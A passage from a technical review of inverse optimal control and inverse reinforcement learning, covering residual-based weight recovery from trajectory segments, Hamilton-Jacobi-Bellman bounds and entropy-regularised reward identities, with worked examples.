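- a unicycle that moves at constant speed and chooses how fast to turn
- a thin elastic rod held at both ends by robotic grippers

No agent chooses the rod's resting shape, but that shape locally minimises elastic energy, so the unknown weights are the rod's stiffnesses. Distance along the rod takes the place of time.

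For each system, the researchers drew 50 random sets of boundary conditions and gave every method one perfect trajectory per trial. The averages were:

| System | Weight error, residual method | Weight error, bilevel method | Time, residual method | Time, bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic | 6.35 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.03 × 10⁻² | 4 s | 280 s |
| Unicycle | 2.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.27 × 10⁻² | 2 s | 448 s |
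| Elastic rod | 3.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.38 × 10⁻² | 1 s | 95 s |

The other two methods were Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning and maximum margin planning, which searches for a cost that makes the demonstration better than every alternative by a margin. Their weight errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.97. Abbeel and Ng's method, which does not aim to recover the weights, still matched the demonstrator's feature totals fairly closely.

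The comparison favours the residual method because, with perfect data from an optimal agent, the true weights make the residual exactly zero, leaving only error from numerical tolerances. The bilevel method also ran with a general-purpose search instead of the faster algorithms that Mombaur and colleagues discuss. On the linear-quadratic system, the bilevel method's predicted trajectories were very close to the recorded ones, with a squared error of about 0.00001, although its weights were noticeably wrong.

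In a second experiment, the true cost included an extra term, made of sine and cosine waves in the states and controls, that the known features could not represent. All four methods found costs that approximately reproduced the recorded trajectories. When the extra term was large, the residual method did about as well as the others. As the term shrank, the residual method's trajectory error kept falling, while the other methods levelled off near the accuracy they had reached without the extra term. On the rod, all four levelled off because the forward solver stopped at its tolerance. The experiment used only one set of boundary conditions per system. Johnson and colleagues left noisy data and wrong dynamics for later work, and wrote that it was not yet clear which observations would make their method fail.

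### Recovering weights from a segment

Recordings are often incomplete because a sensor fails, an object blocks the camera, or an observer needs an answer before the movement ends. *Discrete-Time Inverse Optimal Control*, by Molloy, Inga Charaja and colleagues, treats recovery from whole sequences and from truncated ones as separate problems. Truncated sequences are difficult to use because the agent chose its controls partly for the sake of what happened after the recording stopped.

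Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, showed that a single costate, the one at the segment's end, can represent everything after the segment. In discrete time, the costate equation gives each costate in terms of the weights and the next costate, so repeated substitution expresses every costate inside the segment in terms of the weights and the end costate. Substituting these expressions into the control conditions leaves linear equations whose only unknowns are the weights and the end costate. The coefficients of these equations form the recovery matrix.

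*Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2020) contains an example small enough to work by hand. The state follows xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ, and the cost is the sum over k of w₁xₖ² + w₂uₖ², with true weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5. The first two observations are x₀ = 10, u₀ = −3.58 and x₁ = 6.42, u₁ = −2.30.

The control condition for the first observation is 2w₂u₀ + p₁ = 0, or

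−7.16w₂ + p₁ = 0.

This is one equation with two unknowns besides the scale, so it cannot settle the weights. When the second observation arrives, the costate equation p₁ = 2w₁x₁ + p₂ allows the analyst to replace p₁ with 12.84w₁ + p₂. The second control condition adds a new equation, which gives

12.84w₁ − 7.16w₂ + p₂ = 0

−4.60w₂ + p₂ = 0.

Subtracting one from the other gives 12.84w₁ = 2.56w₂, so w₂/w₁ is 5.0, the correct value. With w₁ = 1, the costate p₂ is 23, which means that a small increase in the distance from the target at that point would add about 23 times as much to the remaining cost. Two observations of a longer movement are enough to find the ratio, and the analyst doesn't need to know when the movement ended.

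The recovery matrix here has the rows (12.84, −7.16, 1) and (0, −4.60, 1). In general, each new observation requires rewriting the existing rows in terms of the new end costate, then appending one row for each control. With q features, n state variables, m controls and l observations, the matrix has ml rows and q + n columns.

The vector of true weights and true end costate satisfies every equation, so it lies in the matrix's null space, the set of all vectors that the matrix sends to zero. If the rank of the matrix is q + n − 1, the null space is a single line, and any nonzero vector on it contains the true weights up to a common factor. This rank requires at least (q + n − 1)/m observations, rounded up, which is two in the example.

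The rank also gives information about the choice of features. Jin and colleagues prove three results:

- If the list contains all the features that matter and the rank reaches q + n − 1, any irrelevant features receive a weight of zero.
- If two different combinations of features explain the whole trajectory, the rank stays below q + n − 1 however long the segment is.
- As long as the list contains all the features that matter, the rank cannot exceed q + n − 1. A rank of q + n is therefore a sign that a feature is missing.

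A long list of candidate features is less likely to omit a relevant one, but it requires more data and makes it more likely that several combinations fit.

### Why KKT methods fail on segments

KKT methods for plans, such as those of Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues and of Englert and colleagues, assume that the recording covers the whole task. If the task has no final cost, the costate beyond the last step is zero because no future cost remains. Applying the same equations to a segment wrongly sets its end costate to zero.

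In the two-observation example, this mistake removes p₂ from both equations. No nonzero weights then satisfy both, and least squares with weights that sum to 1 gives w₂/w₁ ≈ 1.6 instead of 5. The agent is still pushing hard at the step the method treats as the last, where pushing can achieve nothing, so the estimated weight on pushing is too low.

Jin and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated linear system with two state variables, one control and 100 time steps. The true weights were 0.507 and 0.845 on the squared state variables and 0.169 on the squared control. The KKT methods needed about 25 observations to converge to these weights when the segment started at the first step, and about 60 when it started at the third. When it started at step 6, 54 or 84, they converged to 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 and stayed there until the recording reached the end of the task. The negative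 weight rewards values of the second state variable that are far from zero, which the true cost penalizes.

They give two reasons for the failure besides the missing end costate. Most of the movement happened in the first ten steps, so a segment that started late missed most of the information. The KKT methods also estimate every costate along the segment together with the weights, and having so many unknowns can make the solution non-unique. The recovery matrix gave the right weights after around 20 steps from every starting point, well above the theoretical minimum of four observations for this system. Rounding errors caused small fluctuations where the state was close to zero.

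The continuous-time method of Johnson and colleagues leaves the costate free at both ends of the recording, so it does not wrongly set the end costate to zero, but they tested it only on complete trajectories.

Noise usually gives the recovery matrix full rank, so Jin and colleagues compare its two smallest singular values, which measure how close the matrix is to losing rank in two different directions. They extend the segment until the second smallest is at least 100 times the smallest.

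They tested this rule on a simulated two-joint arm whose movement lasted 2,000 steps. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, the average segment grew from 65 to 289 steps. The error in the weights stayed below 0.2 per cent because the algorithm used more data. This was a mild test of noise, since 0.001 radians is less than a tenth of a degree in a joint angle. Adding four irrelevant features to the two true ones lengthened the average segment from 101 to 414 steps and raised the error from 0.17 to 0.32 per cent.

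### Recovery while the data arrive

An observer following a vehicle in real time needs to improve an estimate with each observation without storing the whole history. Molloy and colleagues achieve this by running the costate equation forwards instead of backwards. Every later costate then depends only on the weights and the initial costate p₀, so the number of unknowns stays fixed. The method updates a few fixed-size matrices at each step and then discards the observation.

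Running the equation forwards requires inverting the matrix of derivatives of the dynamics with respect to the state. The inverse does not exist if, for example, two different states of a linear system lead to the same next state under the same control. Molloy and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the matrix is invertible may be restrictive.

The method makes the costate equation hold exactly and minimises only the residual of the control condition, whereas Johnson and colleagues allow errors in both. *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (2026) extends a hard-constrained method of this type from single agents to swarms.

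Controls often have limits. When a control is at its limit, the control condition need not hold as an equation, so the observation only bounds the weights, as with the driver at the speed limit. Molloy and colleagues' method assumes the limits are known and skips the residual at those steps. It still updates the costate there, so the observations before and after those steps remain connected.

Their uniqueness condition is again a rank test. With one weight fixed at a positive value, q + n − 1 unknowns remain, and the method has a unique answer if the stored matrix, without the fixed weight's row and column, has rank q + n − 1. The rank never falls as data arrive, so once the answer is unique, it stays unique. If the trajectory is optimal for some weights and the fixed weight's true value is not zero, the unique answer is the true one up to scale.

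The rank test can also succeed for a trajectory that is not optimal for any weights. The method then still returns a single answer, but it is wrong or meaningless. The remaining residual is a separate check. It is zero for optimal data, and a large value means the weights are unlikely to be useful.

Molloy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft whose controller regulated its pitch. The model had three state variables, two control surfaces and five unknown weights, with true values 1, 4, 2, 3 and 6. At least one control was at its limit from step 6 to step 33. The method could not determine the weights before step 6, but it found them at step 35, two steps after the limits stopped binding. Tighter limits, which bound for longer, delayed the result further. A simpler version that discarded all data until the limits had stopped binding always took longer.

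*Extended Kalman Filtering for Recursive Online Discrete-Time Inverse Optimal Control* (Zhao and Molloy, 2024) handles noisy measurements explicitly, which the methods above do not. It uses a filter that keeps a running estimate of the weights and the uncertainty of that estimate. At each step, the filter predicts the next measurement from the current weight estimate, then uses the prediction error to correct the estimate. The filter also works when sensors measure only some of the states and controls, and the paper gives conditions under which the filter's error stays bounded.

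The filter loses the main advantage of residual methods because each prediction requires solving the forward problem. It also requires the starting state and the length of the task. It still takes less computation than an earlier filter that solves the forward problem about 2q + 1 times per step for q weights, or about 11 times for five weights.

### Unknown limits and the choice of window

Both states and controls can have limits, such as the maximum speed of a person's joints, and observers often do not know them. Chen, Baček and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Dynamic Systems with Inequality Constraints*, treat the largest and smallest observed values of each variable as possible limits. They add a multiplier to the optimality conditions wherever a variable reaches one of these values, and set the multiplier to zero everywhere else. They then choose the weights, costates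 and multipliers that minimise the squared residual, which is a convex problem. A multiplier clearly different from zero indicates a real limit.

If a variable is constant throughout the segment, the data do not show whether it is at an upper or a lower limit. Chen and colleagues decide which by using prior knowledge, such as a joint's neutral position.

A longer segment, or window, gives more accurate weights but delays the answer. The algorithm starts with 10 steps and extends the window until the average squared residual falls below 10⁻⁸. If the recording ends first, it reports that there was too little information.

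They tested the new method on a simulated two-joint arm with true weights of 0.3 and 0.7, starting from different points in a 100-step movement. With no limits, the recovery matrix gave valid estimates from all 95 starting points. This fell to 68 with a speed limit on one joint and 47 with limits on both. All 90 of the new method's estimates were valid in each of the three cases. With limits on both joints, its typical error in the first weight was about 0.00001, compared with 0.066 for a fixed window of five steps and 0.003 for a fixed window of 20.

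These results come from noise-free simulations, and the method cannot handle obstacles in the arm's workspace. Chen and colleagues also note that it does not guarantee a unique solution. A small residual is a weaker stopping rule than a rank test, because an uninformative segment can have a zero residual for many weights. The extra multipliers make the residual even easier to reduce.

### Demonstrations that carry too little information

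A demonstration is least informative when nothing happens in it, as when the agent in the two-step plan is already at its target. The end of a completed movement is almost as uninformative, so the first ten steps can be more useful than the last fifty. A demonstration in which the agent's controls are always at their limits is also uninformative.

If the data are noise-free, more of them help only if they add independent equations. In a linear system with a quadratic cost, an agent that starts twice as far from the target in the same direction follows the same path at twice the size. The equations from the larger path are the old ones multiplied by two, so they add no information. A start in a different direction can add independent equations.

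In control engineering, persistence of excitation means that data vary enough to give unambiguous estimates. Molloy, Inga and colleagues, in *Inverse open-loop noncooperative differential games and inverse optimal control*, derive conditions of this type for both single agents and games between several agents. For agents in a random environment, *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) assumes that the recording includes every state the expert has a non-negligible probability of visiting. A recording of a driver on an empty motorway would fail this requirement if the driver also regularly meets heavy traffic.

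The requirements are stricter when the dynamics are unknown. Suppose that ẋ = ax + bu, with a and b unknown, and that the agent always applies u = −kx. The recording then shows only ẋ = (a − bk)x, which many pairs of a and b fit. If k changes as a deadline approaches, the recording contains several such equations, and the analyst can separate a from b. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, use this variation to recover both the dynamics and the weights of a linear-quadratic agent. They assume that the final cost is a known multiple of the running cost on the state.

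A demonstration can also pass a rank test and still be nearly useless for recovering the weights. Yu and Ni replace this yes-or-no test with three numbers that measure how varied the states are, how much the agent's feedback rule changes over time, and how clearly different weights lead to different residuals. Their error bounds grow rapidly as any of these numbers approaches zero, so slight noise can cause large errors in the weights.

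## Bellman and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman residuals for an optimal agent

The Bellman equation compares each action with every alternative, so it can prove that recorded behaviour is globally optimal, whereas first-order conditions compare the behaviour only with slight variations of it. But the equation contains the value function, which the analyst doesn't know and has to find along with the weights.

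### Inequalities on the reward

Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the agent's action π(s) in every state. The value of following this policy satisfies

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′).

The policy is optimal if no single change of action improves on this value. Since R(s) and γ are the same for every action, the condition is

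Σ p(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

When this holds everywhere, V solves the Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so no other policy can do better, even one that changes many actions at once.

To eliminate V, write the values and rewards as vectors. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's policy, and Pₐ the matrix for taking action a in every state. The equation for the values becomes V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the condition gives the inequalities that Ng and Russell published in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*:

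(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Everything except R is a known number, so the inequalities are linear in the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, they are also linear in the weights.

### A world with two states

Take a world with two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other. It moves at A and stays at B.

From B the agent collects r(B) at every step forever, so V(B) = r(B)/(1 − 0.9) = 10r(B). From A it collects r(A) once and then continues from B, so V(A) = r(A) + 9r(B). Moving at A and staying at B are both best if V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to r(B) ≥ r(A).

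The complete policy therefore shows only that B is at least as rewarding as A. Rewards for A and B of 0 and 1, −100 and 100, or 0 and 0 all fit. Watching for longer would not help, because the analyst already knows what the agent does in every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. If rewards can also depend on the action, even more reward functions fit, partly because of potential shaping.

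### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell proposed a linear program that picks one reward. It maximises

Σₛ minₐ [(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R]ₛ − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality inequalities and a limit |R(s)| ≤ Rmax, where the minimum runs over the actions the agent did not choose. The first sum is a margin, which measures how far the agent's action beats the next best one. Without the limit, the program could increase the margin forever by scaling up the reward. The penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states.

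In the two-state world the margin is r(B) − r(A) in both states. With Rmax = 1, the program maximises 2(r(B) − r(A)) − λ(|r(A)| + |r(B)|). The solution is r(A) = −1 and r(B) = 1 when λ is below 2, and r(A) = r(B) = 0 when λ is above 2. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the size of the recovered reward depends entirely on the analyst's choice of Rmax and λ.

The linear program can also return a reward with a margin of zero in one state if the margins elsewhere are large enough. A small error in transition probabilities estimated from data may then make the agent's action suboptimal in that state. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead require a margin of at least 1 in every state and minimise Σ|R(s)|. This excludes the zero reward, but it doesn't always give a unique answer. In the two-state world, rewards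 of 0 and 1 give the same sum as rewards of −1 and 0.

With a number of samples proportional to d² log(nk)/β², the recovered reward provably makes the agent's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities, with high probability. Here n is the number of states, k is the number of actions, d is the largest number of possible next states, and β is the largest margin achievable in every state by a reward whose absolute values sum to 1. If the agent is indifferent between two actions under every reward that fits, β is zero and no finite number of samples is enough.

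In simulations with seven states and seven actions, the method succeeded in almost all of 30 random problems soon after the sample size reached this bound. The linear program and three other methods did much worse. The discount factor was only 0.1, so future rewards hardly mattered. With five possible next states and the same β, raising the discount factor to 0.9 would multiply the bound by about 70,000.

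### Soft margins

Some agents leave no room for a margin. If an agent moves at both A and B, the inequalities are r(B) ≥ r(A) and r(A) ≥ r(B), so only equal rewards fit. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version that permits violations at a price. The unknowns are the weights w, the values V(s) and a slack variable ξ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every action the agent did not choose. The program minimises

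½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ(s,a)

subject to

V(s) = w·φ(s,π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′)

V(s) ≥ w·φ(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) + 1 − ξ(s,a).

Each slack is the amount by which the agent's action falls short of a margin of 1 over an alternative, so a slack above 1 means that the alternative is better. The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized. The problem is a convex quadratic program.

With one weight for each state, the program recovers rewards of −0.56 and 0.56 with no slack for the agent that moves at A and stays at B, provided C is at least 0.31. With C = 0.1, the rewards shrink to −0.18 and 0.18, and each state has a slack of 0.68. For the agent that always moves, the program returns zero rewards and a slack of 1 in each state, whatever the value of C, which the analyst should treat as a failure to explain the behaviour.

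These programs need an inequality for every state and alternative action, which is impossible when the states are continuous. The usual remedy, described in lecture slides from Brown University (2024), is to impose the inequalities at a sample of states and write the reward as a weighted sum of features. Violations are allowed but penalized, because the policy may not be exactly optimal for any combination of the features.

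### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

In continuous time, let v(x) be the least cost of reaching a target from state x. Over a short time dt, the Bellman equation is

v(x) = minᵤ [ w·φ(x,u) dt + v(x + f(x,u) dt) ].

Expanding v to first order, subtracting v(x) and dividing by dt gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

minᵤ [ w·φ(x,u) + ∇v(x)·f(x,u) ] = 0, with v = 0 at the target.

If the task has a fixed deadline, v also depends on time and the equation has an extra term, ∂v/∂t. Along an optimal trajectory, the gradient ∇v is the costate of the minimum principle.

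The expression in brackets is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman residual, h(x,u). It measures the rate at which a control adds extra cost compared with the best choice. For the true weights and value function, h is nonnegative for every permitted state and control, and zero along an optimal demonstration.

The residual must be both zero along the recording and nonnegative for all states and controls. Suppose that ẋ = u, the cost is qx² + u², and the agent always applies u = −2x. With v = px², the residual along the recording is (q + 4 − 4p)x², which is zero for any pair with q = 4p − 4. One such pair is p = 1 and q = 0, which penalizes only the control. But with this pair, the control u = −x has a residual of −x², so the recorded control is not optimal. The residual is nonnegative for all x and u only if q ≥ p², and the only pair that satisfies both requirements is p = 2 and q = 4. The minimum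 principle gives the same q for this trajectory.

### A bound on how far the demonstration is from optimal

Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, search for the cost and the value function together. Both are polynomials with unknown coefficients, so the features are products of powers of the states and controls. The basic method finds the smallest ε for which these conditions hold:

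- h(x,u) ≥ 0 for every permitted state and control
- the average of h over the recorded points is at most ε
- v = 0 at every target state
- the integral of h over a chosen region is 1, which excludes the all-zero answer

If the average over a whole demonstration of length T is at most ε, the demonstration costs at most εT more than the best possible trajectory. The proof takes three steps:

1. Along any permitted trajectory from a starting state z to the target, v changes at the rate ∇v·f, so the integral of h equals the trajectory's cost minus v(z).
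2. Since h is never negative, every such trajectory costs at least v(z).
3. The integral of h along the demonstration is at most εT, so the demonstration costs at most v(z) + εT.

For example, suppose an agent must travel the last metre to a target and can choose any speed s up to 1 metre per second. Its cost per second is 1 for time plus ks² for speed. For k = 4, take v = 4x, where x is the remaining distance. The residual is 1 + 4s² − 4s = (1 − 2s)², which is zero at s = 0.5 and positive at every other speed. If the agent travelled at 0.6 metres per second, the residual was 0.04 for 1.67 seconds, so the trip's cost was at most 0.067 above the minimum. Direct calculation gives a cost of 4.067 at s = 0.6 and 4 at s = 0.5, so the bound is exact here.

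Pauwels and colleagues work out which values of k fit an agent of this kind. If the agent moves at a constant speed s below the limit, only k = 1/s² fits, which is 2.78 for a speed of 0.6. If it always travels at the limit, any k from 0 to 1 fits, and if its speed varies, no value fits.

With several demonstrations, the bound applies to their total excess cost, so one demonstration could be much worse than the average. Recorded points also give only an estimate of the average along the full trajectories. Pauwels and colleagues show that, for n randomly sampled points and polynomials of fixed degree, the possible error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also prove a slightly weaker bound, (T + 2)ε, for a version that allows small violations of the other conditions.

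First-order conditions provide no such bound. Suppose that ẋ = u, the running cost is (x² − 1)² + u², and the agent stands still at x = 0 forever. The costate p = 0 satisfies the minimum principle exactly, so the first-order residual is zero. But the cost of standing still grows by 1 per second, while moving towards x = 1 can have a total cost of only 4/3. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman residual does detect this mistake. At x = 0 and u = 0, it is 1 for every choice of v, because ∇v is multiplied by a speed of zero.

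### The price of checking every state

Testing h ≥ 0 point by point would take infinitely many tests, so Pauwels and colleagues require h to be a sum of squared polynomials, with extra terms for the limits on states and controls. A sum of squares cannot be negative, and a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix constraints, can search for one. For any fixed degree, this requirement is stricter than nonnegativity, but raising the degree makes the approximation as accurate as needed.

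The main matrix for polynomials of degree 2k in n variables has (n+k)!/(n!k!) rows. At degree 10, that is 252 rows for five variables and 3,003 for ten. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables and 7 controls, so it would need 65,780 rows. Pauwels and colleagues handled five variables at degree 10 and wrote that larger problems would need specialised techniques.

Searching over all polynomial costs also produces many useless answers. One is a cost of the form ∇g·f, whose total over a trajectory depends only on the start and end states, so adding it to the true cost does not change the best route between given endpoints. Another is a cost that is zero on the recorded behaviour and positive elsewhere. For example, 1 − u² perfectly fits an agent that always moves at full speed, with |u| = 1. The condition on the integral of h excludes a cost consisting only of ∇g·f when the agent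 can steer between any two states in the chosen region, but it does not exclude 1 − u².

Pauwels and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the cost coefficients, which favours costs with few terms. They tested it on an agent that leaves the interval from −1 to 1 as quickly as possible, so its true cost is 1 per unit of time. With 100 recorded points and no penalty, ε was very small but the recovered cost was far from the true cost. Adding the penalty let the method recover the constant cost. The residual remained larger near the centre, where the true value function has a kink that a polynomial cannot match.

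The same pattern appeared in two-dimensional exit problems and a three-dimensional system related to the unicycle. The method chose among 70 or 126 cost coefficients using 20 to 50 recorded points. It recovered the true cost accurately at a suitable penalty strength and failed completely without a penalty. These tests suited the method because the data were noise-free and every true cost had at most four nonzero coefficients.

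Fewer costs fit the demonstrations when the agent has more actions to choose from, because it has rejected more alternatives. If the actions do not affect the state, every cost that depends only on the state fits.

### Fitting value functions to recorded trajectories

Other methods avoid the search over all states and controls by assuming a particular structure. The dynamics are ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, and the cost is Q(x) + uᵀRu, where Q is a weighted sum of state features and the matrix R sets the price of the controls. The residual h is then a convex quadratic function of u, so the best control without limits is the point where its derivative is zero:

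2Ru + g(x)ᵀ∇v(x) = 0.

This equation removes the ambiguity in the earlier example. With u = −2x and v = px², it gives p = 2, and setting h = 0 then gives q = 4. The two equations are jointly linear in the cost weights and the coefficients of v, so least squares can solve for them. This saves computation, but the guarantee is weaker because the equations apply only at recorded states.

*Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space* (Kamalapurkar, 2018) uses this approach while the agent is still moving. The observer doesn't know the agent's linear dynamics and measures only positions and controls. The algorithm estimates the velocities and dynamics, inserts them into the two equations and solves for the weights, with one control weight fixed to set the scale. Early estimates of the dynamics are poor, so the algorithm deletes its stored data when better estimates become available.

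The solution is unique only if the stored data meet an excitation condition, which is again a rank test. The algorithm therefore keeps the data points that make the solution most stable. Kamalapurkar proves that, once the errors in the estimated states and dynamics vanish, the remaining error in the weights is proportional to the error in approximating the value function.

In a simulation with four state variables and two controls, the algorithm successfully estimated the cost. But at every time step, it also queried the agent for its action in a randomly chosen state, which an analyst with only recordings cannot do.

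More data cannot always satisfy the excitation condition. Jabbari Asl and Uchibe (2025), in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, point out that solving for all the unknowns at once can fail for some systems, such as linear systems whose cost includes products of different state variables. They split the problem into two stages:

1. Adjust R and the coefficients of v by gradient descent until the control formula reproduces the recorded controls.
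2. Hold them fixed and find the weights in Q by least squares, using the fact that the cost paid over any interval equals the fall in v.

For an interval from t₁ to t₂, the equation in the second stage is

∫Q(x)dt = v(x(t₁)) − v(x(t₂)) − ∫uᵀRu dt.

The method requires no model of the dynamics and no derivatives of the recorded states. The data still have to vary enough to separate the features in Q, but they no longer have to determine v and R at the same time. The method solves the forward problem only if g(x) is unknown, and then only once, to find a starting point. If the gradient descent stops at a poor local minimum or produces a negative state cost, the algorithm starts again from new initial values.

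The aim is to find a cost that reproduces the agent's policy, and this cost may differ from the agent's own. In a test on a nonlinear system with two state variables and one control, the true cost was x₁² + x₂² + u². After rescaling so that the control weight is 1, the recovered cost was about 0.66x₁² + 0.34x₁x₂ + 1.00x₂² + u². Every coefficient of the policy computed from the recovered cost was within 0.001 of its value in the true policy.

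The difference is almost exactly a cost of the form ∇g·f, the type that Pauwels and colleagues identified. The control in this system acts directly only on x₂, so the control formula does not depend on the coefficient of x₁² in v. The method can therefore leave that coefficient near its starting value and compensate by changing Q in the second stage.

A simulated quadrotor gave a similar result. The true cost put a weight of 3 on errors in each of roll, pitch and yaw. The recovered weights were 2.4, 1.5 and 2.1, but the resulting controller had almost the same gains as the original. This is probably because the three rotations are nearly independent, so the cost for each can be scaled separately with little effect on the controller. Anyone who read these weights as the pilot's priorities would wrongly conclude that roll mattered more than pitch.

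Jabbari Asl and Uchibe also tested their method on a linear system with errors of up to 3 per cent in each measurement and up to 10 per cent in the assumed effect of the controls. Its policy errors were similar to those of an earlier method that needs a model of the dynamics. They did not report the errors in the weights. They warn that the second stage can be inaccurate when the states stay close to zero, because errors in approximating v and Q then dominate the equation. Their remedy is to apply deliberately varied controls to a second system with the same dynamics, which is possible for a robot in a laboratory but rarely for a person.

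## Bellman residuals for agents that choose with some randomness

A driver who takes the motorway on nine days and the back road on the tenth satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation only if the two routes are exactly equally good. The equation makes no use of the nine-to-one split. If the analyst assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often, but not always, the analyst can infer from the split how much better the motorway is. Under this assumption, choice frequencies give an exact formula for the reward.

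### Two descriptions of the same agent

Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Machine-learning researchers usually assume an entropy-regularised agent. The entropy of a policy in state s, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how random its choices are. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards and entropies, so in each state it picks the probabilities that maximise Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a) plus the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, gives the softmax rule:

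π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), with the sum over all actions b.

The maximum is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b). Combined with the definition of Q, this gives the soft Bellman equation. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the agent takes the better one 73 per cent of the time, and V is 1.31 instead of the ordinary maximum of 1.

Economists reach the same equations from a dynamic discrete choice model, in which the agent always takes the best action but the analyst can't see everything that matters to it. In each period, every action's reward includes a random shock ε(a), which the agent observes and the analyst does not. The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, so the chance that a shock is below x is exp(−e^(−x−0.577)). Multiplying these chances over all actions gives the chance that every total Q(s,a) + ε(a) is below x:

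exp(−e^(−(x−V(s))−0.577)), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b).

The best total follows the original distribution shifted by V(s), so its mean is V(s). A similar calculation gives the softmax rule for the probability that each action is best. Kang concludes that it is impossible to tell from recorded states and actions whether an agent values randomness or has hidden shocks.

Doubling all the weights doesn't change the choices of a perfectly optimal agent, but it makes an agent that chooses with some randomness take the better action more often. If the gap between the two Q-values grows from 1 to 2, the agent takes the better action 88 per cent of the time instead of 73. The data therefore determine the size of the weights, but only relative to the amount of randomness. If the shocks have an unknown scale τ, the choices determine only r/τ, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification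 and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out.

### The reward identity

Taking the logarithm of the softmax rule gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q with its definition gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The reward is the log-probability of the action, plus the value V of the current state, minus the discounted expected value of the next state. The analyst can estimate the log-probability directly from behaviour, but V is unknown. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* that replacing V with any function gives a reward that produces the same policy, so the analyst needs a normalisation to select one reward.

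A common normalisation is an anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows in every state. For that action, V is the only unknown in the identity:

V(s) = r(s,anchor) − log π(anchor|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,anchor) V(s′).

This equation is linear in V and has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Once V is known, the identity gives the reward of every other action.

Suppose a firm owns a machine that is either new or worn, and decides each month whether to keep or replace it. A machine that the firm keeps is worn next month, and a replacement is new next month. The firm replaces a new machine in 20 per cent of months and a worn one in 40 per cent. Replacement costs 2 and the discount factor is 0.9. With replacement as the anchor action, the values are

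V(new) = −2 − log 0.2 + 0.9V(new), so V(new) = −3.91

V(worn) = −2 − log 0.4 + 0.9V(new) = −4.60.

The rewards for keeping the machine are then

r(new, keep) = log 0.8 + V(new) − 0.9V(worn) = 0.01

r(worn, keep) = log 0.6 + V(worn) − 0.9V(worn) = −0.97.

Without solving the firm's decision problem, the analyst has found that running a new machine costs almost nothing and running a worn one costs about 1 a month.

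If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the identity becomes

w·φ(s,a) − V(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) = log π(a|s),

which is linear in the weights and values together. Suppose that the analyst doesn't know the replacement cost but assumes that it is the same in both states and that running a new machine is free. The four combinations of state and action then give four equations for two weights and two values. The solution is a replacement cost of 2.01 and a cost of 0.98 for running a worn machine.

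With more states than this, the equations would usually outnumber the unknowns and could leave a residual, but a reward with a separate value for every state and action never leaves one. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, the model can explain any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent chooses this way.

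### From nested searches to estimated policies

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid repeatedly solving the forward problem, as Rust's bilevel method for bus engines does. Under the softmax rule, the difference between two actions' log-probabilities in the same state equals the difference between their Q-values. An analyst can therefore estimate the choice probabilities first, use them to calculate the differences in Q-values, and then estimate the reward. In 2012, Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd instead imposed the Bellman equations as constraints in a single optimisation problem.

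All three methods need the transition probabilities, which are easy to estimate for a machine with two states but impossible to estimate when ten variables with 20 possible values each produce about ten trillion states. Newer methods therefore try to work directly from recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state.

### The problem with one sampled next state

Let δ = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a) be the residual computed from one recorded next state s′. Its average over all possible next states is the true Bellman residual, but the average of its square is too large:

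average of δ² = (true residual)² + γ² × variance of V(s′).

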